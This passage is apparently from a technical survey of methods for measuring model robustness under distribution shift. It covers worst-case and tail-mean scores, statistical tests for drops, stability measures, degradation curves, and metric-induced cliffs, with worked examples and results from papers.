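The simplest case is ten settings with the same true loss and independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero. For a model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or about 1.26 points, so the worst-case loss comes out roughly 1.9 points too high. The excess grows slowly with the number of settings and quickly as the number of items per setting falls:

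| Settings | Excess in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 items each | Excess with 100 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8 points | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 points | 10.0 points |

Error in the clean score does not add to this bias, because it moves all of a model's losses by the same amount. If the evaluator uses the same photographs in every setting, the errors are correlated, which makes the bias smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two settings, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$, which reduces it from 1.9 points to about 1.4.

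The bias is largest when the true losses are close together. B's loss in its worst setting is 40 points higher than in its second worst, so noise almost never changes which setting has the largest measured loss. A's losses are only a point apart, so its measured maximum will usually be too high. Noise therefore makes the steady model look somewhat worse but adds almost no bias to the collapsing model's maximum, which narrows the measured gap between them.

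### Checking a worst-case result

The most direct remedy is for the evaluator to find the worst setting with one half of the test items and measure the loss there with the other half. The second measurement has no upward bias, because its errors did not affect which setting was chosen. It may underestimate the true worst case, since the chosen setting may not be the worst one. Halving the data also makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

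Paired tests extract more information from the same data. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide whether a compressed language model is less accurate than the original. That comparison changes the model and keeps the questions the same, but the arithmetic also works for one model on clean and shifted versions of the same items. Let $b$ be the number of items the model gets right when clean and wrong when shifted, and $c$ the number it gets wrong when clean and right when shifted. Items with the same outcome both times give no information about the direction of the change. If the shift makes no difference to accuracy, each of the $b+c$ disagreements is equally likely to go either way, so $b$ has the same distribution as the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin.

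Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 80% to 78%, with 50 images going from right to wrong ($b = 50$) and 30 from wrong to right ($c = 30$). An evaluator who treats the two accuracies as independent gets a standard error of 1.8 points for the difference, so the 2-point loss could easily be chance. The paired standard error is 0.9 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 50 or more of the 80 changes would be from right to wrong less than 2% of the time.

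Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test to correct for having picked the worst setting, which pairing alone does not do. They express each task's result in standard errors, take the largest, and repeatedly simulate fair coin tosses for all the tasks to see how often chance produces a maximum that large. The test selects the task with the strongest evidence of a drop, which may not be the task with the largest drop in points. Their pooled test instead adds up the disagreements from all tasks. In their synthetic experiments, the pooled test was better at detecting damage spread over many tasks, and the max drop test was better when only one task was affected. The max drop result also depends on how the evaluator divides the questions into tasks, while the pooled result does not.

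The two tests gave different results for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights stored in 8 bits, which lost 0.11 points over six benchmarks. The pooled test gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.21, while the max drop test gave 0.014. The lower value only suggests damage in one task, because the paper reports tests of ten variants of this model. If none of them had degraded, at least one p-value that small would still appear about 13% of the time.

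A third remedy is to compute an upper limit for every setting such that all the limits hold at once. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement-learning policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. The policies control simulated robots, and an episode counts as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. The main experiments combine three levels of noise on the policy's observations with three on its actions, and run 10,000 episodes in each of the nine configurations. The paper computes an upper confidence limit on the failure rate in each configuration. To have 90% confidence that all nine limits hold, it divides the permitted 10% risk of error by nine (the Bonferroni correction). The largest limit is then a valid upper limit on the worst true failure rate, whichever configuration it occurs in. A policy passes in a configuration if its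 limit there is at most 5%.

The correction can change whether a policy passes. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes without noise. It did not pass because its corrected limit was 5.10%, above the 5% threshold, but it would have passed with an uncorrected 90% limit of about 4.9%. Otherwise, the correction requires fairly few extra episodes. If no failures occur, showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 episodes for a single configuration and 88 for each of nine.

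*CORE-RL* also reports a case where noise reversed the ranking of two policies. In a task where a robot has to reach a goal, the policy trained using TRPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour failed in 2.9% of noise-free episodes, against 12.3% for TRPO without the penalty. With both kinds of Gaussian noise at their highest level, the policy trained with the penalty failed in 68% of episodes and the other in 38%. With 10,000 episodes, sampling error cannot explain differences of this size. But GS and colleagues trained each policy only once, with a single seed, so the bounds account for random variation between episodes but not between training runs. The bounds also apply only to the nine combinations of noise levels tested, not to levels in between.

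Simultaneous bounds are useful only if each is reasonably tight. The bounds on failure rates are within about a point of the measured rates. The paper's lower bounds on average reward are much looser because they use a cruder inequality that depends on the full range of possible rewards. One policy with a measured average reward of 26 has a lower bound of −274.

### Between the average and the maximum

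An evaluator who finds the average too forgiving and the maximum too dependent on one setting can use something in between. One option is the tail mean, which for the worst two settings of five is 13.5 for A and 24 for B. A power mean raises each loss to a power $q$, averages the results and takes the $q$-th root:

$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

With $q = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum.

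| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five losses | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Mean of the worst four | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Mean of the worst three | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Mean of the worst two | 13.5 | 24.0 |
| Maximum | 14.0 | 44.0 |
| Power mean, $q = 2$ | 12.1 | 19.8 |
| Power mean, $q = 10$ | 12.7 | 37.5 |

B scores better than A only on the plain mean. Dropping the mildest setting from the average puts A ahead, and among the power means A takes the lead at about $q = 1.1$.

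Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, apply the tail mean to individual examples, such as patients, to find the subpopulation a model handles worst. For a worst fraction $t$ of a list of settings, the formula they build on becomes:

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{tK}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(L_i - \eta,\, 0)\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a cut-off, and only losses above it enter the sum. For B with $t = 0.4$, the best cut-off is 4. Only the loss of 44 exceeds it, so the result is $4 + 40/2 = 24$. The formula also works for fractions that do not correspond to a whole number of settings.

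The tail mean only modestly reduces the upward bias from noise. If ten settings have the same true degradation, the mean of the worst two scores is still 1.27 standard errors too high on average, compared with 1.54 for the maximum.

*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) compares image classifiers under small changes to their inputs. It takes the power mean of the loss over all permitted changes to an image, then averages over images. The table shows results for three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when each pixel may change slightly. The figures are a continuous loss, not percentages, and no clean score has been subtracted. The last column comes from a search for the most damaging change.

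| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Worst change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained classifier, which was trained on images altered to fool it, is the worst of the three on average and by far the best in the worst case. At $q = 10$ it beats the ordinary classifier but is still behind the one trained with random noise. The first and last columns alone would show that the ranking reverses, but not where.

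These values are hard to compute for large $q$, because a few rare changes with very high loss determine the result and random sampling seldom finds them. Rice and colleagues instead start from random changes and gradually shift the sampling towards changes that cause high loss, then take the geometric mean of the losses along the way. For the ordinary classifier at $q = 1{,}000$, plain random sampling gave 1.216 and their method gave 4.991. An incomplete search therefore makes the worst case over an enormous set of possible changes look too low, which is the opposite of the error described earlier, where noise makes the maximum over a fixed list of settings look too high.

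Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) object in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that $q$ is hard to choose or interpret because it has no clear relation to how robust the resulting model is. The figures of Rice and colleagues support this, since the same $q$ gave a value close to the worst loss found for one set of changes and far below it for another. When the permitted changes were flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, the ordinary classifier's power mean at $q = 1{,}000$ was 4.889, and the worst loss found was 5.625. With changes to individual pixels, the power mean at the same $q$ was 4.991, and the worst loss was 18.142.

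Robey and colleagues instead propose ignoring a stated fraction of the possible changes and taking the worst of the rest. The fraction is easy to interpret, and they argue that a few rare changes otherwise have too much influence on how a model is trained. With only a few settings, however, this rule can hide a collapse. If it ignores the worst 20% of the five settings, A scores 13 and B scores 4. B's score leaves out its collapse in setting 5, and would still be 4 if its accuracy there were zero. The tail mean avoids this problem because it includes the worst losses at their full size.

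*ControlledShifts* combines the performance ratios within each benchmark using a geometric mean, which penalizes imbalance. For example, ratios of 1 and 0.25 have an arithmetic mean of 0.625 but a geometric mean of 0.5. It then takes the arithmetic mean over the shifted benchmarks, so a good result on one can still offset a bad result on another.

### The smallest damaging shift

All the measures so far start from a set of shifts and report the loss. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, instead start from the largest average loss the evaluator would accept, $y$, and report the smallest shift that would push the model's average loss above $y$. They argue that people can usually say how much error or cost they would tolerate, but not how large a distribution shift to expect.

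To measure the size of a shift they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a list of settings with original frequencies $p_i$ and new frequencies $w_i$, the measure is:

$$I_y = \min_{w}\left\{\sum_i w_i \ln\frac{w_i}{p_i} \;:\; \sum_i w_i L_i \ge y\right\}$$

A higher value means a more stable model. The smallest shift that reaches the threshold multiplies each setting's frequency by $e^{\lambda L_i}$ and rescales the frequencies to add up to one, with $\lambda$ just large enough to reach the threshold. Computing the value therefore requires a search over only $\lambda$.

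Suppose the five settings start out equally common and the permitted average loss is 13 points. B's average loss exceeds that limit if setting 5 rises from 20% to about 25% of use, which gives B a stability of only 0.007. A's exceeds it only if setting 5 rises to about 46% and the mildest setting falls to about 5%, which gives A a stability of 0.27. If the permitted loss is 20 points, no mixture of these settings makes A exceed it, so A's stability is infinite, while B's is 0.12.

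Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on an American health survey, using data from 2015 to predict whether low-income people had recently visited a doctor. They asked how much ten characteristics, such as employment, education and health status, would have to shift before the error rate reached about 44%.

| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (gradient-boosted trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
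| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest average error but also the lowest stability score. On data from later years, its performance fell substantially, while logistic regression and the random forest held steady. The researchers traced the drop to LightGBM's heavy reliance on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed over time. This is stronger evidence than most robustness scores have, because the stability score was computed without the later data. However, the score also rated logistic regression well above the random forest, and the two did about equally well in later years.

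The measure has a statistical cost, which the paper works out for costs that have no upper limit and whose large values become rare at an exponential rate. With $n$ observations, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like:

$$n^{-\min\left(\frac{1}{2},\; \frac{\alpha}{\sigma y}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ describes how quickly large losses become rare, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0.5 and 1 that describes the shape of the distribution. For low thresholds the rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$, and halving the error takes four times as much data. If $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the threshold is about four times the average loss, the rate is about $n^{-1/4}$, and halving the error takes sixteen times as much. The rate is slower because a high threshold makes the estimate depend on the rarest and largest losses, and any sample contains few of them. Accuracy losses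 have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but samples of them also contain few observations in the tail.

Changing the frequencies of observed cases also never produces a new kind of case, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this limit. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a shift to cases that the original distribution rules out is infinitely large. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that their tail mean has the same restriction, so data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

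Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, relax this restriction by letting the smallest damaging shift alter the data points themselves as well as their frequencies. The evaluator sets a penalty for each kind of change. On income data from California, they compared three small neural networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one whose training gave extra weight to high-loss examples. Ordinary training was the least stable. Adversarial training was the most stable when the penalty for altering data points was low, and the reweighted training was the most stable when the penalty for changing frequencies was low. The same pattern appeared in data on health insurance and on deaths from COVID-19, so an evaluator who uses this measure still has to decide which kind of shift to worry about.

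## Experiments that increase the shift step by step

When shifted settings have a natural order, such as images with increasing noise, an evaluator can measure how a model's score falls from its clean value to its worst. The evaluator trains the model once, tests it at each level of severity, and plots its score against severity to produce a degradation curve. The test items should be the same at every level apart from the shift, so that harder items cannot cause a fall in the curve. Some tests of language models use input length or the number of instructions as the measure of severity.

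### Reading a degradation curve

Two invented models, E and F, have the following accuracies at severities 0 to 5:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| F | 90% | 90% | 89% | 51% | 50% | 50% |

E declines steadily and F falls off a cliff between severities 2 and 3. Several numbers can summarise such a curve. The slope is the change in accuracy per step, usually taken from the straight line that fits the points best. The area under the curve, divided by the range of severities, is the average height of the curve. With accuracies $s_0$ to $s_5$ joined by straight lines, it is:

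$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{s_0}{2} + s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + \frac{s_5}{2}\right)$$

The largest single-step fall is the biggest drop in accuracy between neighbouring severity levels. The threshold severity is the level at which accuracy falls below a stated value.

| Summary | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Average degradation | 24 points | 24 points |
| Worst-case degradation | 40 points | 40 points |
| Average height (area) | 70% | 70% |
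| Fitted slope per step | −8.0 points | −10.2 points |
| Largest single-step fall | 8 points | 38 points |
| Severity at which accuracy reaches 80% | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| Severity at which accuracy reaches 60% | 3.75 | 2.76 |

The area, the average degradation score and the worst-case degradation score do not distinguish the two models. Only the largest single-step fall distinguishes them clearly. Their slopes differ a little, but a straight line does not fit any part of F's curve. F does better on threshold severity if the evaluator requires 80% accuracy, and E does better if the requirement is 60%.

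Someone who has tested only mild shifts can predict the rest of E's curve from its first two steps, but can't predict the rest of F's from its one-point loss by severity 2.

The spacing of the steps affects how abrupt a fall looks, so an evaluator can check the result by adding tests at half-steps. E's largest fall then shrinks to about 4 points, while F's stays near 38 if the drop really is abrupt.

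### Models that lead at one severity and fail at the next

ImageNet-C has five severities, but its scores average over them. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* examined what such averages leave out, using eleven degrees of shift, numbered 0 to 10. Its main image set is handwritten digits with random noise added to each pixel. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.08. A second set simulates low-light photographs, which are darker and grainier.

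The researchers trained a large pool of small convolutional networks on clean digits and digits with the mildest noise. They trained some in the standard way and others with one of more than 20 methods designed to help models cope with unfamiliar data. The models that did best at degree 4 lost more than 10% of their accuracy on average at degree 5, and they were often much worse than other models under stronger noise. The results on the low-light photographs were similar.

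The table shows five of the training methods. Each figure is the average accuracy of the three models, out of 20, that did best at degree 4.

| Training method | Small network: degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 | ResNet-50: degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| SD | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
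| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

Among the small networks, CAD and Mixup are within a point of each other at degree 4, but Mixup is more than 10 points better at degree 6. Testing only up to degree 4 would not have shown this advantage.

The study repeated the experiment with EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50, which have roughly 14 and 68 times as many parameters as the small network. It concluded that larger networks help, because the best models at different degrees differed less under strong noise, but that extra capacity may never eliminate the difference. Results for individual methods are more mixed. ResNet-50 is far better than the small network with standard training but far worse with Mixup. Of the nine methods with reported figures, ResNet-50 is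 clearly ahead at degree 6 in three and clearly behind in four. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because ResNet-50's results vary widely between runs. Its three CAD models at degree 5, for example, have a standard deviation of 22 points.

To explain the sudden falls, the researchers made heat maps of the image regions that two of the models relied on. The model with standard training used small local details, while the CAD model used more of the digit's overall shape. Noise destroys local details early, so a model that depends on them does well until they stop being informative and then fails quickly. This explanation is plausible, but a few heat maps from two models are weak evidence for it.

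Doing well under a strong shift does not guarantee doing well under a mild one either. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also did well on mildly noisy ones. But training on clean and strongly rotated digits gave limited protection against small rotations and sometimes made the results worse. In the low-light set, adding the darkest photographs to the training data reduced accuracy even on clean ones.

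Accuracy fell most steeply in networks pre-trained on very large image collections. The researchers froze CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, and trained only a simple classifier on top of it to recognise clean digits. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP scored 98.1% on clean digits and 55.4% at the mildest noise level. A transformer version fell from 98.8% to 89.7%. Networks trained from scratch on the same clean digits did much better under mild noise. Adding mildly noisy digits to the classifier's training data raised the ResNet-50 version's accuracy at that noise level to 95.9%. The researchers suspect that this kind of noise was very rare in CLIP's original training data. Rotation is more common in photographs, and under rotation the pre-trained networks were only slightly worse than the others when the shift was mild or moderate, and much better when it was strong.

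### Severity and actual damage

A degradation curve shows how one model responds as the data move up a severity scale. A strong shift may also make the task harder for any model, for example by making digits illegible. An evaluator can check this by training a second model on the shifted data. The brittleness study includes this comparison for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. At degree 4, the network scored 12.4% with a classifier trained only on clean digits and 87.4% with one trained on degrees 0 to 4. The noisy digits were therefore still readable, and at least 75 points of the loss came from unfamiliarity.

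In some experiments, the loss in performance closely follows the measured severity of the shift. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator that turns lists of random numbers into realistic pictures. They trained classifiers on pictures from one region of the space of possible lists and tested them on pictures from regions that overlapped less and less with it. They defined the intensity of the shift as the fraction of the test region outside the training region. For finished images, where that fraction can't be calculated, they used the average distance from each test image to the nearest training image.

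Accuracy fell mostly linearly with distance from the training data. Friedman and Chowers call the slope of this line the "robustness slope", and a slope of zero means no degradation. Training on randomly altered copies of the images made the line less steep, although sharp drops of around 10% remained. Doubling the training images from the same region made almost no difference, but training on images from the whole space removed the degradation. Distance seems to have mattered here because it measured how much of the test region the model had never seen.

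*Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) also found that damage grew with severity in simulated detectors of interference with satellite navigation. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen disturbed signal than to a randomly chosen normal one; guessing gives 0.5. The study covered four kinds of interference and thirteen detectors, some with settings learned from data and some built on physical rules. The learned detectors were trained on full-strength interference, and all thirteen were then tested on weaker interference, which is harder to detect.

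| Strength of interference | Mean loss of AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.064 |

Nearly three quarters of the rise came in the last step. Shift and loss were positively correlated in 42 of the 52 combinations of detector and interference, and 30 of those correlations were statistically significant. Baweja points out that an increase is unsurprising, since weakening the signal a detector reads must make its task harder. The more useful finding is that detectors with similar scores at full strength deteriorated at very different rates. Those that combined all five available measurements lost 0.013 on average, while learned detectors restricted to one lost 0.033.

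In one dataset of real recordings, a transmitter sent fake GPS signals at increasing power. Detectors calibrated at the lowest power had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.67 there, but their AUCs fell below 0.5 at the highest power because a strong fake looks healthier than the genuine signal. Stronger interference was therefore harder to detect, the opposite of the simulation result. Since the relationship between interference strength and difficulty can reverse even within one paper, an evaluator has to establish which direction makes performance worse for each kind of shift.

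Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, found no reliable relation between how severe a shift was and how much damage it did. They tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two forecasting models that predict new series without further training, on road traffic data from three datasets. In each dataset they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter hours, and one group of sensors with sensors elsewhere, for nine shifted settings in total. They measured severity by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount by which readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

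In seven of the nine settings, the models did at least as well under the shift as without it. The largest weekend loss was in the San Diego data, where error rose by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM, although this setting had the lowest measured severity in its dataset. Quiet hours had the highest severity in every dataset, but both models forecast them more accurately than rush hours.

Across all 18 combinations of model and setting, the rank correlation between severity and damage was −0.51, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). This negative correlation does not show that severe shifts are good for forecasts. The 18 results are not independent, because both models faced the same nine settings. Averaging the two models' results in each setting gives a correlation of −0.47 with a p-value of 0.20, which chance could easily produce.

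The settings also differ in difficulty. A quiet road at night is easier to predict than a rush hour, whatever data the model learned from. When Bishi and colleagues measured how much each model's advantage over a simple historical average shrank, which partly corrects for difficulty, the correlation was 0.02. The San Diego weekends were still the worst case. The count of seven also depends on how the sensors are grouped, and a different grouping reduces it to six.

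Their explanation for the mismatch is that these models rescale their input. Before forecasting, each model subtracts the mean $m$ of the recent readings and divides by their standard deviation $s$. It forecasts on that standard scale and then reverses the operation:

$$f(x) = s\,g\!\left(\frac{x - m}{s}\right) + m$$

Multiplying every reading by a positive number $a$ and then adding $b$ changes the mean to $am + b$ and the standard deviation to $as$. The input to $g$ does not change, so the forecast becomes $a f(x) + b$. If a weekend adds 1,000 vehicles to every reading, including the ones to be forecast, the measured distance is 1,000 but the error does not change. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in the released models, apart from small rounding errors.

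The argument proves that a more severe shift need not do more damage. It does not fully explain the results, because the correlation was still negative (−0.56) when the distance was calculated on rescaled data. In another experiment, a network trained only on San Diego weekdays had an average weekend error of 29.27 vehicles per 15 minutes, while one trained on the same amount of mixed data, including weekends, had an error of 15.35. This suggests that the damage depended on whether the model had learned from weekends, which a distance between two sets of traffic readings does not measure.

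A severity scale is most meaningful when each step removes or distorts more of the information the model uses and the test items otherwise stay the same. Added noise usually meets both conditions, but a statistical distance between naturally different groups may meet neither. In that case, it is only a hypothesis that a larger distance harms the model more, and the evaluator should test it before interpreting the slope of a curve.

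### Drift towards a constant output

A model that has collapsed still produces outputs, and these follow a pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often move towards a single constant. This constant is close to the best answer the network could give without looking at the input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

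$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. For a standard classifier, the solution gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common labels, each gets a probability of 10%.

A typical layer multiplies its input $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds constants $b$, called biases. Training tunes the weights to patterns in familiar data. In the proposed mechanism, an unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well, so $W\phi(x)$ is smaller. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further. By the last layers, the output comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every image.

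Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking signal in networks trained on digits and small photographs. When they replaced the signal in a late layer with zero, the output was close to the optimal constant. A theoretical analysis of simplified networks supports the finding that the signal shrinks. It shows that in deep, wide networks, inputs must lie close to a very narrow set of directions to produce a large output. The drift towards the constant appeared across eight datasets, in convolutional networks and in a transformer for text.

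This could explain how a gradual change inside a network makes accuracy drop suddenly. Suppose the evidence in an image puts the correct label 6 units ahead of its nearest rival, while the biases favour the rival by 1 unit. If noise reduces the evidence to a fraction $k$ of its original strength, the correct label leads by $6k - 1$, so the network is right until five sixths of the evidence is gone. Accuracy collapses if most images have similar leads, because they change label at about the same severity, and declines gradually if the leads vary widely. Kang and colleagues measured how close outputs came to the constant, not the shape of accuracy curves, so the link to accuracy is an inference. It fits the results of the brittleness study, in which the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 settled at about 10% accuracy under heavy noise, as it would if it gave every digit the same label. Random labels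 would give the same figure, though.

Not all shifts move outputs towards the constant. Adversarial changes to an image strengthened the internal signal and pushed outputs further from the constant. A network that estimates people's ages drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but with impulse noise it instead predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. In such cases, the model's answers are confidently and systematically wrong.

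The evidence on naturally different datasets also has weaknesses. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how easily a separate classifier could tell the test data from the training data. As they acknowledge, a test set containing only one familiar kind of image would count as very unfamiliar, although the network should handle it well. They enlarged the shift in their Amazon review data by keeping only the reviews the model had misclassified, which probably favours uncertain outputs.

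The drift toward a constant output can be useful if that output is a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each action: 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same label earns $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ on average, so the best constant action is to decline. As the images became noisier, these networks declined more often, even though they hadn't been trained on noisy images, while ordinary classifiers almost never declined. This is graceful degradation in Dymond's broader sense.

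### Cliffs created by the metric

A sudden drop in score may also come from the way an evaluator scores the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known version of this argument. Language models seem to acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow, and the paper argues that many of these jumps result from metrics that turn smooth changes into abrupt ones. Suppose a task requires $L$ tokens (pieces of text, such as the digits of a sum) and the model gets each right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$, which changes linearly with $p$.

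The same arithmetic applies when performance falls under a shift. If the accuracy per token drops by 5 points at each step and an answer has ten tokens, the two measures give very different curves:

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens correct | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Whole answers correct | 100% | 60% | 35% | 20% | 11% | 6% |

Ordinary classification accuracy can have a similar effect, because it depends only on whether the correct label has the highest probability. If that probability falls gradually from 90% to 40% in a two-label task, the answer counts as fully right until the probability drops below 50%, and fully wrong afterwards.

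Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic problems with four models of the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong digits in the same outputs fell smoothly. On a larger set of test problems, the smaller models, which had seemed to score zero, did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only for the top choice.

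Later work found jumps that remain after a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training. Performance began to improve at a certain level of training loss, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among the cases where changing the metric does not remove the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested. These studies concern abilities that models gain through size or training, so we cannot tell from them how often cliffs under distribution shift are artefacts, but the same methods can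 be applied to those cliffs.

The most direct way to test whether a sudden drop comes from the metric is to rescore the same outputs with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct label. If the new curve declines smoothly, the metric caused the drop. More test items and smaller steps in severity also help show whether an apparent drop to zero is real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) compares several continuous measures and treats a jump as genuine if it appears in all of them at the same point. The brittleness study measured only accuracy, so some of its steep drops could look more gradual on a continuous scale.

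Schaeffer and colleagues also used a numerical score for jumps, which BIG-Bench had introduced. Leaving out its sign, it divides the range of the curve by the typical size of a step:

$$\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

For the invented models at the start of this section, the score is 5 for E and 40 for F. The score is crude, though. Measurement error could easily turn F's two one-point steps into two-point steps, which would roughly halve its score. With few data points, the score can also miss an obvious jump. In the survey's example, results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% yield a score of only 8.5.

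A cliff can harm users even when the choice of metric created it. If a user needs every digit of a sum to be right, the fall from 100% to 60% in the table is the loss that user experiences. Similarly, a self-driving car acts on the label its classifier chooses, even if that label scored only slightly higher than the others. The continuous measure is useful because it may reveal the approaching failure at severities where accuracy still looks normal.

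Averaging over seeds can cause the opposite error and hide a real cliff. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models of the same design with many seeds and found that their results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. Results could also vary this way between seeds under a shift. If five runs each fall from 90% to 10% in a single step, but each at a different severity, their average declines by a steady 16 points per step. An evaluator should therefore plot each run's curve separately before calling a design's degradation gradual.

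## Comparing architectures under one protocol

Researchers test whether an architecture is responsible for how a model fails by training several designs on the same data, with similar training budgets and roughly equal parameter counts, and running the same stress tests on each. This prevents differences in data or test difficulty from favoring one design, but settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers may still suit some designs better than others. Much of the recent evidence comes from neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve families of differential equations.

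### What equal treatment leaves out

Training settings can have a very large effect. The creators of The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations, published example results for two Fourier neural operators and two convolutional networks, all trained with largely shared settings and a limit of 12 hours per run. Later papers treated these figures as benchmarks. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues, 2026) kept the 12-hour limit but tuned one of the Fourier designs separately for each task. The tuned model beat both published Fourier results on 15 of 17 tasks, even though it received less input than the originals. Its error was 22 times smaller than theirs on sound waves in a maze and at least 27 times smaller on flow over a planet's surface. On a task where one fluid sinks through another, its error was 0.13, while all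 four published errors were above 10, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores 1.

On five tasks, the tuned Fourier design beat the best published result, which came from a convolutional network. Pincha and colleagues point out that nobody has given the convolutional networks the same tuning, so these results do not show that the Fourier design is better.

Models given the same time limit can also differ widely in how much training they get. In 12 hours, the selected models completed between 4 and 596 passes through their training data, and seven of the 17 were still improving when time ran out. On one dataset, tripling the limit to 36 hours cut the error by a further factor of 4.7. Equal parameter counts don't ensure equal computing time either. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) compared five designs of about 22 million parameters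 each. The most accurate was a convolutional U-Net, and the next most accurate needed about 25 times as much computing time.

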